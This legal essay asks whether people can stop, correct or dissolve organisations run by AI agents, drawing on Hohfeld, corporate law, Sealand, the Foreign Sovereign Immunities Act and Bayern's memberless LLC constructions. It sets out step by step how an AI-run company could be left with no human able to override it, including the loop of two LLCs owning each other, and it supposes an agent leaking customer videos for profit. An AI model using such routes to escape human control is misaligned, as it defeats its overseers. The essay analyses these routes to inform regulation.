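# Human override of organisations run by AI, and whether an AI system can claim immunity from lawful control

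## What override and immunity mean for an organisation run by AI

An AI agent is a software system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders, and in a few experiments an agent has run a whole small business. An autonomous AI organisation is one that controls assets or contracts and leaves its ordinary decisions to AI agents, whether or not the law recognises it. Some politicians want the law to recognise such organisations. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), a Future of Life Institute essay that opposes legal personhood for AI. Any law recognising these organisations has to settle who can stop, correct or dissolve one once it is running.

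Suppose the founder of a firm called Captioner sets up an AI agent to write subtitles for companies' training videos. The agent rents computing power by the hour, finds customers, quotes a price per minute of video, sends invoices and pays the bills. After a year it has £30,000, either in an ordinary bank account or in cryptocurrency. The founder checks on it about once a month. Then the agent starts posting customers' unreleased videos on a public site, because public samples bring in orders. Who could stop it?

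*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real case similar to this one. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. A later version, with a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses were trivial, and Anthropic could end the experiment at any time. Captioner is the same sort of business, but nobody is on hand to shut it down.

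### Who could stop the firm

Oversight is the ability of people to see and judge what a system does. Captioner's founder has some oversight because she can read the agent's records, but if she reads them on the first of each month and the uploads begin on the second, she will find out four weeks late. Oversight also tends to weaken over time. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes "automation complacency", in which a system improves and needs less from its operator, who starts to assume that it is infallible and watches it less.

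Override is the power to stop, reverse or replace a system's decision, or to shut the system down, regardless of what the system would otherwise do. A person can have the power to shut a system down without having any power over its individual decisions. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Kurki (2019) imagines a bank that lets an AI system run a trading subsidiary. If the subsidiary has a board that can cancel large trades afterwards, the board can override the system on individual trades. If the bank has promised not to interfere in the trading at all, it cannot cancel individual trades, but it can still revoke the whole arrangement. Parents are in roughly the reverse position, because they can control what an adolescent does with her own money but cannot abolish her separate legal existence and make her property theirs.

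Switching off Captioner's agent stops the uploads, but the videos already uploaded stay on the public site and customers don't get their subtitles. Someone with the power to override individual decisions could take the videos down and let the rest of the business carry on.

The founder, as owner, can achieve either result most directly. She can change the agent's instructions, cancel the server contract or close the bank account, if the contracts are in her name and she still has the passwords.

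The developer of the underlying model can stop Captioner's agent by cutting off access if it hosts the model, but that refunds nobody. If the agent runs on its own copy, the developer cannot switch it off. The Law Commission finds that control is similarly divided in medicine. A hospital has immediate control over a diagnostic system because it can stop using it, but may have had little influence over the design. The firm that prepared the training data may have had a great deal of influence, though it is far removed from the patient's care.

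A court has no switch to turn the agent off either, so a judge gives orders to people and companies, here the founder, the bank and the server company, and can punish those who disobey. This works well if the £30,000 is in a bank, which will freeze the account when a court orders it to. It works much less well if the money is in cryptocurrency and only the agent's software has the key.

Governments work through regulators, police and prosecutors, who usually have to learn of a problem before they can act on it. An agent that acts every minute can do a lot between two inspections. Gardhouse and colleagues studied the European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI systems, and concluded that intermittent monitoring does not equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or intervene in what they do.

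### An AI system is a thing in law

Nobody can bring a claim against Captioner's agent. According to *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), Western legal systems divide the world mainly into persons, who hold rights and duties, and things, over which persons hold those rights and duties. AI systems count as things. The Law Commission said in July 2025 that AI systems have no separate legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and a claimant has to find a human being or a company to hold accountable.

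That was still the position on 7 July 2026, when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to a law firm's summary, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and divides responsibility among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. However, people harmed by an AI system's acts cannot seek compensation through vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that the rule does not apply because an AI system is not a legal person and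 so cannot commit a legal wrong.

The statement does not bind any court and covers only the private law of England and Wales. Writers elsewhere describe much the same position. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder with a startup full of agents, which lack legal personhood, and argues that it is hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for them. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) treats AI as an instrument or thing that legal persons use. The best-known exceptions look weak. In 2017, Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot named Sophia and a Tokyo district gave "residency" to an AI system. The Law Commission mentions both and notes that some commentators suspect they were publicity.

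It is less certain how long the law will keep classifying AI systems as objects. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the distinction between persons and objects works best when the objects are predictable and under somebody's control. An agent that finds its own customers is often neither predictable nor controlled, but this mostly makes it harder to assign blame. For override, object status is about as convenient as the law can offer, because an owner can switch an object off, sell it or wipe it, and a court can have it seized, without giving it a hearing first.

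### A company is a person and can still be stopped

Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. The Law Commission describes it as a bundle of rights and obligations that differ from one kind of person to another. The most familiar example is the company, but Indian law has extended a form of personhood to temples, and New Zealand law has done the same for a river. Brakel traces the modern company to the Dutch East India Company, which from 1602 could own goods and go to court separately from the merchants who funded it.

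Suppose the founder registers Captioner as a company. The company now owns the £30,000 and is the party to every contract. The agent is still a thing that the company uses. The founder also gains limited liability, the rule that a company's owners lose no more than they put in when the company cannot pay. If the leaked videos cost a customer £400,000, the customer can take the company's £30,000 but normally cannot take the founder's house to cover the remaining £370,000. The founder may still be liable for her own carelessness.

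English law attaches conditions to limited liability, and the Law Commission cites a description of it as a "privilege". A company has to register with the state, disclose its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file accounts every year. Registration therefore creates the new legal person and also gives the courts an address and a list of names.

Personhood does not put the company beyond control either. Its shareholders can replace its directors. A court can fine it or issue an injunction ordering it to stop what it is doing. If it cannot pay its debts, a court can wind it up. A liquidator then takes over from the directors, sells the company's assets and pays the creditors as much as the proceeds allow. Finally, the company is dissolved and its legal personhood ends, whereas a court cannot end a human being's legal personhood over an unpaid debt.

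Kurki goes further and argues that personhood can consist of burdens alone. Enslaved people in the American South answered to the criminal law for their acts while other people owned them. A legal system could likewise put duties on an AI system and disable it if it broke them. The threat would not depend on the system fearing death, since a system that pursues a goal would avoid conduct likely to get in the way of that goal.

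Kurki also doubts that a company with one owner becomes a person in the full sense when an AI system runs it. He compares it to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with but the master could take back at will. An owner who can revoke the arrangement at any moment has only extended his own legal reach. Kurki would call the AI system a legal person if its control of the company were complete and irrevocable, as in the schemes for companies without human members. He seems right to focus on revocability, because whether the founder can take Captioner back matters more for control than whether the law calls it a person.

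### Hohfeld's definition of an immunity

Lawyers still use the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of immunity. A person has a legal power when he can change someone's legal position by his own act, as a car's owner can by selling it. A person has an immunity when another party has no such power over her on some point. A landowner is immune from her neighbour, who cannot sign her land away. She is not immune from a sheriff with a court's writ to sell the land for her debts, though the law may protect some of her fields from that sale.

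An immunity therefore always holds against a particular party and in a particular respect. Captioner, as a company, is immune from its customers, who cannot close its bank account or rewrite its contracts, but it is not immune from the court. Calling an AI organisation "immune" tells readers very little unless they also know from whom and in what respect.

Hohfeld also distinguished legal power from physical power. A thief can drive a car away without becoming its owner, and a court may have full legal power over a cryptocurrency balance that no official can access. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that goes to court on behalf of animals, draws a related distinction between a claim, which concerns what others should not do, and an immunity, which concerns what they legally cannot do. If a statute made it a crime to switch off an AI system, the system would have a claim, but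 people could still physically switch it off. If an organisation run by AI had an immunity from dissolution, an order to dissolve it would have no legal effect.

### Four meanings of an AI's "immunity"

Sovereign immunity is the rule that, with some exceptions, one country's courts do not hear cases against another country's government. It belongs to states and their organs, so Captioner could have it only if it were part of a state. Publishing a declaration of independence would not make Captioner a state.

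Other people have in mind rights against the state that a constitution protects from ordinary officials and sometimes from the legislature. The Nonhuman Rights Project gives freedom from slavery as an example. Kurki imagines a law under which nobody may own a robot and trying to shut one down counts as attempted homicide. Such a law would take away the owner's override and probably much of the state's. Brakel distinguishes this "thick" personhood, which includes the vote and free speech, from the "thin" personhood that companies have. He fears that AI systems with speech rights would challenge even modest rules in court, such as requirements to label AI-generated content. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, since the United States Supreme Court protects the political speech of companies. But he is right that a legislature can grant the ability to own a bank account without granting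 the ability to defeat a regulation.

A third use of the word "immunity" concerns the people behind the system. One reason the Law Commission lists against giving AI systems legal personality is that developers could use them as "liability shields". Brakel describes a case in which a firm sets up an AI entity, has it take risks that the firm would not take in its own name, and lets it fail when things go wrong. *Beyond Tools and Persons* reports a similar worry from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant about people who hide behind autonomous proxies. The AI entity itself has no immunity in such a case, because a court can take everything it owns and close it down. The arrangement protects the founder, and the remedy is to hold her liable for what the entity does or to make her insure it.

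An organisation has practical immunity when the law may stop it but nobody actually can. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI system that seeks out funding, pays its own server costs and outlives the person who made it. Captioner might come close to this if its founder died without leaving any passwords and its money were in cryptocurrency. The court would have full authority but nobody to give an order to, except a server company that might be abroad and that the agent could replace. The paper suggests a remedy from maritime law. Because shipowners are often far away and hard to hold to account, a court can arrest the ship itself and hear the claim against it, and the law could make an ownerless AI system answerable in the same way. Personhood would then be a means of control, because it would give the court a defendant, but software, unlike a ship, doesn't have to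 come into a port where an officer can board it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) addresses the same case by proposing a registration system. An agent with no clear owner could not register, and an agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired. Every service inside the system would then refuse to deal with it, but a server company outside the system could keep accepting its payments.

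## How the law has treated organisations that claimed to be sovereign

An AI organisation that wanted sovereign immunity would have to become a state or belong to one. A few people already describe AI systems as sovereign, most conspicuously at Sensay Island. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025) describes it as a micronation, or self-declared country, on a privately owned island off the Philippines. Sensay Island's founder, Dan Thomson, runs a British AI start-up called Sensay. According to Egypt Independent, he declared the micronation and installed a council of chatbots modelled on historical leaders, including Winston Churchill, Eleanor Roosevelt and Marcus Aurelius. NDTV reports that over 12,000 people have registered to become residents. Egypt Independent adds that the island will have no international legal recognition and may not be able to form a working government.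 Thomson, rather than the chatbots, declared independence and chose which leaders would sit on the council.

In June 2026 Bourn Collier, a lawyer in Bermuda, wrote a "Declaration on Sovereign Agents" with help from Anthropic's Claude. The promoters' press release, GlobeNewswire's *'Bermuda Declaration on Sovereign Agents' Introduced at Maryland Blockchain Week* (2026), defines a sovereign agent as one that answers in its own name and has exclusive control of something like a private key, the secret code that authorises payments from a cryptocurrency account. Eight of the declaration's 12 articles make claims for such agents, including standing before the law and the capacity to hold property. The other four accept governance, accountability and "legitimate authority". The project is less radical than it sounds, because Collier is asking for legal personhood with duties attached, and an agent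 that signed would be submitting to the law.

By mid-July, seven agents had "affirmed" the declaration on a test network. The press release does not identify who ran them or what instructions they had. If an operator told an agent to sign, the signature is effectively the operator's. No clear case is known of an AI system claiming sovereignty on its own initiative, although such a claim could easily go unreported. But people have claimed sovereign powers for their companies and platforms for centuries, and governments have often dealt with such claims.

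### Companies that ruled territory

The Dutch East India Company, which has come up in a debate between Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari over companies run by AI, held sovereign powers. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, granted them in a charter of 20 March 1602. The charter gave the company a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and allowed it to build forts there, appoint governors, keep soldiers, set up courts and make treaties with local rulers. But the company had to make the treaties in the name of the States General, and its governors swore loyalty to both the States General and the company.

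The Dutch state repeatedly renewed the Dutch East India Company's charter, but took back control of the company and its possessions between 1796 and 1799. By the 1790s the company was deep in debt. Revolutionaries with French support founded the Batavian Republic in 1795, and the new government dismissed the directors and put a state committee in charge from March 1796. The constitution of 1798 transferred the company's possessions and debts to the state, which let the charter expire on 31 December 1799.

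The English East India Company is a harder case. Elizabeth I gave it a trading monopoly on 31 December 1600. In 1661 Charles II added the power to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and later charters allowed it to coin money and raise troops. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, whose army the company had defeated the year before, granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal. By 1803 the company had about 200,000 soldiers, and Parliament had been trying to control it for 30 years.

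| Year | Measure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Regulating Act | The company had to show ministers its correspondence from India, and the Crown appointed judges to a new court in Calcutta |
| 1784 | India Act | A government Board of Control supervised its civil and military policy |
| 1813 | Charter Act | It lost its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Charter Act | It stopped trading and governed India in trust for the Crown |
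| 1858 | Government of India Act | The Crown took over its territory, its government and its army |
| 1874 | Dissolution, under an act of 1873 | The state bought out the shareholders and the company ceased to exist |

Neither company was ever immune from the government that chartered it. In Hohfeld's terms, each had legal powers over other people, including the power to try and punish them, while its own government kept the power to change or end the arrangement. Parliament was slow to use that power over the East India Company, which was useful to it and had many friends there. Its chances to act came when the company needed a loan in 1772 and when the charter came up for renewal, every 20 years from 1793. A government that licensed an AI organisation for a fixed term would have the same kind of chance at renewal, provided it had not come to depend on the organisation by then.

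The East India Company's army was in India, but its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where Parliament could threaten their property and dividends. An organisation run by AI agents might have no people whom a government could threaten in this way.

### Sealand and the four tests of statehood

Because a self-declared state has no charter to revoke, courts and governments can only ask whether it is a state at all. They usually start with Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), which requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The convention is a treaty among American states, but lawyers elsewhere also use its list. Vijai Kumar (2024) argues in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* that these criteria are too rigid.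 Grimmelmann (2012) writes in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* that scholars have found them both too broad and too narrow, but that nobody has produced a commonly accepted replacement.

Sealand is an anti-aircraft platform that Britain built in the North Sea, about seven miles off the coast, during the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s, moved his family aboard and declared it a principality. It has issued stamps, coins and passports. In 1978 the Administrative Court of Cologne had to decide whether Sealand was a state, because a German man who had received a Sealand citizenship document had asked it to rule that he was no longer German. According to Quimbee's *In re Duchy of Sealand*, the German authorities had told him that he was still German because Sealand was not a state.

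The court agreed with the authorities on 3 May 1978. *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1978* (1980), a German survey of that year's case law, summarises the court's test for statehood, which requires a territory, a people and a public authority over them. Sealand failed on all three, and an AI organisation would do worse on most of them.

**Population.** The court accepted that Sealand had 106 citizens and 30 to 40 permanent residents, though Grimmelmann thinks the true number of residents was almost always four or fewer. The court still found that the citizens did not form a people, because they had not joined together in a lasting common life and continued to pursue their own interests elsewhere. Walter Leisner, a legal expert, had argued in a 1975 opinion in Sealand's favour that international law sets no minimum number of citizens, but his argument still requires at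 least one. An AI organisation with no human members has no citizens unless its agents count, and an agent that the law treats as a thing cannot be a citizen. Sensay Island's 12,000 registrations would do little to establish a population, because registering on a website does not make someone a resident.

The court held that territory must be a naturally formed part of the earth's surface, which a man-made platform is not. Grimmelmann finds this reasoning strained, with some justification. If people can live on a platform for decades, it is hard to see why its being artificial should matter, especially as the court accepted land reclaimed with dykes. But a looser rule would do little for an AI organisation, whose software runs on servers in buildings on land that already belongs to a state. Moving the servers out to sea would not solve the problem, because the law of the sea gives coastal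 states jurisdiction over artificial islands near their shores. An American court stopped a project to build "Atlantis, Isle of Gold" on a reef off Florida in the 1960s, and Italy's Council of State upheld an order against a platform called the Republic of Rose Island. Sensay Island is natural land, but owning an island does not make the owner sovereign over it.

**Government.** The Cologne court expected a state to look after people from birth to death, with education, help in hardship and subsistence payments where necessary, and said that running casinos was not enough. Grimmelmann calls this a "thick, social-welfare view" of government. Software can already do much of the paperwork for such services, so an AI system might look strongest on this criterion. Other authorities ask only for effective control, meaning the actual exercise of public power over the people in the territory. Bates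 met that test in 1978, when he landed by helicopter and took prisoner a German lawyer who had seized the platform a few days earlier. A council of chatbots cannot keep order on an island or keep anyone off it unless people or machines carry out its decisions, and then whoever commands those people or machines is the better candidate for the government.

**Relations with other states.** The court left this criterion out, and some scholars regard it as more a result of statehood than a condition for it. Article 3 of the *Montevideo Convention* provides that a state's political existence does not depend on recognition. In practice, recognition is important evidence of statehood, and no country recognises Sealand. Its supporters argue that Germany recognised it by accident when it sent a diplomat to negotiate a prisoner's release, and that border officials recognised it whenever they stamped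 a Sealand passport. Grimmelmann dismisses these as "gotcha" arguments, because recognition depends on what a government intends. The same objection would apply to an AI organisation that cited a contract with a ministry or a reply from an embassy as recognition.

### What protected Sealand, and what didn't

Sealand's supporters also rely on an English case from 1968, in which Roy Bates and his son Michael faced firearms charges. The judge acquitted them because the Sealand platform stood outside the three-mile limit of British waters and Parliament had intended the Firearms Act to apply only within British territory. He added that Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to have a firearm in Istanbul or Buenos Aires, but he did not think it had. He did not rule that Sealand was independent. In 1987 Britain extended its waters to twelve miles, which put the platform inside them.

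A gap in a statute can protect an organisation for years, as it protected Bates, but it is not an immunity in Hohfeld's sense, because the legislature can close it at any time. This distinction matters for AI organisations because no statute yet forbids many of the things they could do. Grimmelmann attributes Sealand's survival to the reluctance of Britain's Ministry of Defence to use violence against a family on a platform. He expects that the Royal Navy would act if the platform threatened an important British interest.

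A company called HavenCo tried to build a business on Sealand's claim to sovereignty. In 2000 its American founders put servers on the platform and offered to store data that was illegal elsewhere, beyond the reach of any other country's courts. They promised armed guards and fast connections. HavenCo had only about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The company that ran its cable to England went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage, and the replacement satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

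HavenCo's relations with the Bates family also worsened. In 2002 the family turned down a plan to stream films from the platform, apparently because they feared that the United States would get Britain to put pressure on Sealand. That November Sealand agreed to take over HavenCo and restructure its debts. According to HavenCo co-founder Ryan Lackey, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and in effect "nationalized" the company. Michael Bates disputes his account. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, since it had escaped the courts of established states and so had nobody to protect it from Sealand.

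An AI organisation on a private island would be in the same position. Its host could unplug the servers or keep the money, and if the organisation asked an ordinary court for help, it would have to accept that court's authority.

### Ownership by a foreign government

An AI organisation could get real sovereign immunity if a foreign state owned it. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 governs such cases. A Department of Justice brief quotes Congress's description of the act as prescribing "when and how parties can maintain a lawsuit" against a foreign state or its entities. The act protects a foreign state and any "agency or instrumentality" of it. To qualify as one, an entity must be a separate legal person, and it must be either an organ of the foreign state or majority-owned by it. It cannot be an American company or one formed under the law of a third country.

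Suppose a foreign finance ministry sets up a company called Copperline under its own country's law, owns all the shares, and leaves the trading to AI agents. Copperline meets all three conditions, but the agents fail the first because they are not legal persons. Copperline would fail the third condition if the ministry registered it in Delaware. It would probably fail the second if the ministry held it through another state-owned company, because the Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that the state must own a majority of the shares directly.

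Now suppose that Copperline's agents sell $2 million of copper to a manufacturer in Ohio, take the money and never deliver. The act starts from the rule that Copperline is immune and then lists exceptions. The most important one removes immunity where the claim is based on:

- a commercial activity that the state carries on in the United States;
- an act in the United States connected with a commercial activity elsewhere; or
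- an act abroad, connected with a commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

Courts have to judge whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. Selling copper is commercial even if the ministry spends the profits on its army. The exception depends on the kind of transaction rather than who or what decided on it, so the manufacturer should be able to sue even if an agent agreed the sale without consulting anyone.

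Congress regarded this as existing international law. The copy of the act published by IILJ (2016), an institute at New York University, includes its finding that under international law states have no immunity for their commercial activities. German courts take the same approach. In September 1978, according to *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1978*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that international law no longer requires immunity for a foreign state's non-sovereign acts. But it dismissed a claim against the head of New Scotland Yard over files sent to the German police, because police work is sovereign. By that reasoning, a foreign state's immunity would cover an AI system that handled its police files, but not one that traded copper for it.

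If the manufacturer wins, it still has to collect the money. The act lets creditors seize a foreign state's own property only in limited circumstances, and the current text on GovInfo restricts them to property in the United States that the state uses for a commercial activity there. State-owned companies have less protection. Under the provision in Justia's *2011 US Code* (2011), a company like Copperline that does business in the United States can lose any property it has there once a court has ruled against it under the commercial exception. The manufacturer could therefore take an office building that had nothing to do with the copper.

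The delay before judgment is a more serious obstacle. Copperline has 60 days to answer the claim, and a court cannot freeze its assets before judgment to secure the debt unless Copperline has explicitly waived that protection. Agents that can move money in seconds could empty the American accounts long before the trial. The American government has other means. In a 2023 case about a Turkish state-owned bank, the Supreme Court held that the act does not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. The president can also freeze foreign assets under sanctions law after declaring a national emergency.

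Any immunity Copperline has does not protect it from the ministry, which can waive the immunity, replace the agents or close the company. An AI system that obtained immunity in this way would be harder for foreign courts to control, but one government would control it entirely.

### The rights of an ordinary company

Most companies run by AI would not be owned by a government, but they could still claim constitutional rights against one. Suppose Captioner were an American company and a regulator wanted to shut it down over the leaked videos. Since the 1880s, American courts have treated companies as "persons" under the constitutional guarantee of due process. The government would normally have to tell Captioner what it is accused of and give it a hearing before depriving it of property, and Captioner's lawyers could use that hearing to delay the shutdown.

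In an emergency, the government can sometimes act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that city inspectors could destroy poultry they considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the warehouse company could sue them later if they were wrong. *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) is closer to an override of management. The Court allowed a federal regulator to take over a California savings association and remove its managers before any hearing. Banking was already heavily regulated, so a regulator of AI companies would have a stronger legal position if a statute gave it a similar power in advance.

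Companies also have some protection from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the owner. But it held that an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of a particular violation by showing that the business was chosen under a reasonable general plan. Companies, unlike individuals, cannot refuse to produce documents because the documents would incriminate them. A court could therefore order Captioner to hand over its agent's records, and the search rules would cause the regulator some delay and paperwork.

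The right to compensation applies when a government takes private property for public use. If the state wanted to keep Captioner's software and run the business itself, it would have to pay. It generally owes nothing when it fines a company, stops it from breaking the law or dissolves it for fraud. A seizure can still be unlawful if the wrong official orders it. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress could have removed the steel companies' defence by passing a law that authorised the seizure.

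European human rights law also protects companies' property, but a court may rule only after the company has ceased to exist. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos over tax debts and liquidated it in 2007. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that Russia had violated the company's rights, and in 2014 it ordered Russia to pay the shareholders almost €1.9 billion. Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the country did not have to pay.

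A corporation once obtained something close to true immunity from an American legislature. New Hampshire tried to rewrite the charter of Dartmouth College, a private corporation. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbade the state to impair it. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a legislature could avoid the problem by reserving the right to change a charter when it granted one. States soon began to do so, and Delaware's General Corporation Law still contains such a reservation. A legislature that created a new legal form for companies run by AI would need to include one too.

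## A company with no human members under American law

An existing American legal form may already suit companies run by AI, so a legislature may not have to create a new one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can run a limited liability company (LLC) that no longer has any owners, whom lawyers call "members". An LLC is a legal person, like a corporation, but its founders can arrange its internal affairs largely as they like. Their operating agreement settles who makes decisions, who gets the profits and how the agreement itself can change.

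Bayern chose the LLC because a corporation normally needs a board of human directors. An LLC needs no board, and its members can leave decisions to a manager, a committee or, if Bayern is right, a program.

### How the founder leaves

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps. For Captioner, the subtitling business run by an AI agent, they would be these:

1. The founder registers Captioner as an LLC, with herself as the only member.
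2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the agent decides.
3. She transfers the computers, and any rights in the software, to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The agent would still be a thing in law, but Bayern thinks this would make little practical difference. Captioner could sign contracts, buy a house and go to court, and the agent would decide when. Bayern claims only these private-law capacities and leaves constitutional rights aside.

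The second step extends something that businesses already do. Bayern's short summary of his case, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, gives the example of business owners whose pay depends on a formula so complex that only software can work it out. A court will enforce the result if the operating agreement provides for it. Bayern sees no reason why an agreement that can defer to a program on one question cannot defer to it on all of them. The program need not be intelligent, but a court must be able to verify what it decided. Bayern also argues that such an open-ended agreement is not too vague to enforce, since courts enforce much vaguer ones.

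Until the fourth step, the founder has a complete override. As the only member, she can rewrite the operating agreement whenever she likes, which is why Bayern calls such an arrangement fragile. Kurki's test for whether an AI system really has its own company was whether the owner could take it back, and once the founder withdraws, nobody inside Captioner can do so.

### The 90-day rule

Most of the legal argument is about that withdrawal. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text that the Uniform Law Commission wrote for states to adopt. Under section 701(a)(3) of the model, an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". This rule appears to dissolve Captioner 90 days after the withdrawal.

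Bayern replies that this is a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement doesn't provide otherwise. The 90-day limit is not on the model act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. The official comment on section 701 also describes the section's provisions as default rules, except for the paragraphs on dissolution by a court or by the state. Captioner's agreement could therefore extend or abolish the limit. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", and Virginia's sets no default limit.

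Bayern's most persistent critic is Matthew Scherer, who published a series of essays and a 2019 article against the idea. According to Bayern, Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also argues that the model act requires every LLC to be either member-managed or manager-managed, which seems to presuppose that it has members or managers. Bayern points out that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly lets an LLC exist for a time without members. The model act defines "member-managed" as "not manager-managed", so an LLC with neither members nor managers counts as member-managed. The model act also lets people register "shelf" companies that do not yet have members.

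Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his case is weaker when he moves from a temporary gap in membership to a permanent one. A shelf company is waiting for its first member, and the 90 or 180 days give a company time to find a new one. A court could accept that an operating agreement may lengthen the wait and still refuse to let it last indefinitely. On this reading, Scherer allows memberless LLCs only for brief periods. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, also calls Bayern's interpretation of the New York and uniform statutes "questionable", but still fears that companies run by software are coming.

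German lawyers have argued about the same problem since 1915. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, report that the prevailing German view allows a company to have no members only for a transitional period, after which it must dissolve. One German objection to a longer period is that a company without members has no body able to make decisions, but this objection is much weaker if an AI system can make them.

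Scherer argues more broadly that courts would reject such an absurd result, whatever the wording allows. Bayern responds that single-owner companies, which lawyers once regarded as a dubious loophole, are now common. That history shows that courts can get used to odd companies, but not that they would accept one with no human members, because a single-owner company still has somebody who can change its course.

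### Two companies that own each other

Bayern proposed a second structure for courts that require an LLC to have at least one member. It appears in a footnote to a 2015 article, which a European journal reprinted as *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016). The founder forms two LLCs, say Captioner and Subline, with identical operating agreements that leave all decisions to the agent. She makes each company a member of the other, then withdraws from both.

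Each company now has one member, so the 90-day period never begins. The statutes allow this because a member can be another company. Corporation laws often stop a subsidiary from voting its shares in its own parent, since managers could otherwise use the cross-ownership to keep themselves in office. According to Bayern, LLC statutes typically contain no such rule, and one would hardly matter here because neither company has to vote on anything.

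Some people who reject the first construction accept the second. LoPucki thinks that it satisfies the LLC statutes of all or nearly all American states. He also thinks that Bayern was wrong to rule out corporations, and he tested the point by forming one, BA 230 Corporation, in Delaware. Its founding document provided that an LLC, rather than a board, would manage it, and Delaware's Secretary of State issued the charter. The charter is weaker evidence than a judgment, because no court had to decide whether the arrangement was valid.

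A judge might still rule that two companies with no human members are no more acceptable than one. But LoPucki notes that Delaware courts generally judge a transaction under the section of the law it uses, even if another section would have blocked a different route to the same result. An opponent of the loop would probably need a statute that forbids it.

Even a statute that required human members might do little to preserve human control. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, scattered and mostly strangers, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to agree before anything can change. The members could not in practice override the agent. He also thinks that four friends of the project could achieve much the same result by requiring unanimity and promising not to interfere. To preserve human control, a legislature would therefore have to specify the members' powers, such as replacing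 the agent by a simple majority.

### Why one permissive state may be enough

A founder can register an LLC in any state, even one where it does no business. Courts in other states follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of registration governs relations between a company and its owners and managers. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the United States Supreme Court described this as the principle that only one state should have authority over a corporation's internal affairs. Without the doctrine, a company active in thirty states might face a different rule in each about who elects its directors.

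Suppose Virginia's courts would allow Captioner to have no members and Ohio's would not. If the founder registered it in Virginia, an Ohio court would ordinarily apply Virginia law to decide whether it needs members. Bayern concludes that his argument has to succeed in only one state. Captioner might have to register in Ohio as an out-of-state company, but that would not change its internal rules.

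The doctrine does not cover the company's dealings with other people. Ohio's law of contract, privacy and crime applies to what Captioner does to customers in Ohio, just as it would to a local firm. LoPucki argues that this standard account understates the doctrine's reach. The state of registration also decides who may form a company, what they must disclose, and how far humans must take part in running it. These rules matter most for a company run by software. California applies some of its own company law to businesses based mainly there, but those rules concern matters such as shareholders' meetings, which a company run by an agent could do without.

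### LoPucki's argument about crime

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entities" for companies run by software when no human can change the program or take part in its decisions. He expects them to be most successful in crime. A program can already encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in cryptocurrency without owning a company, but it needs an identity to lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. A company provides one that is legal, cheap and familiar, whereas using a false human identity is a crime that somebody may expose at any time. A company can also change its representatives from month to month without arousing suspicion.

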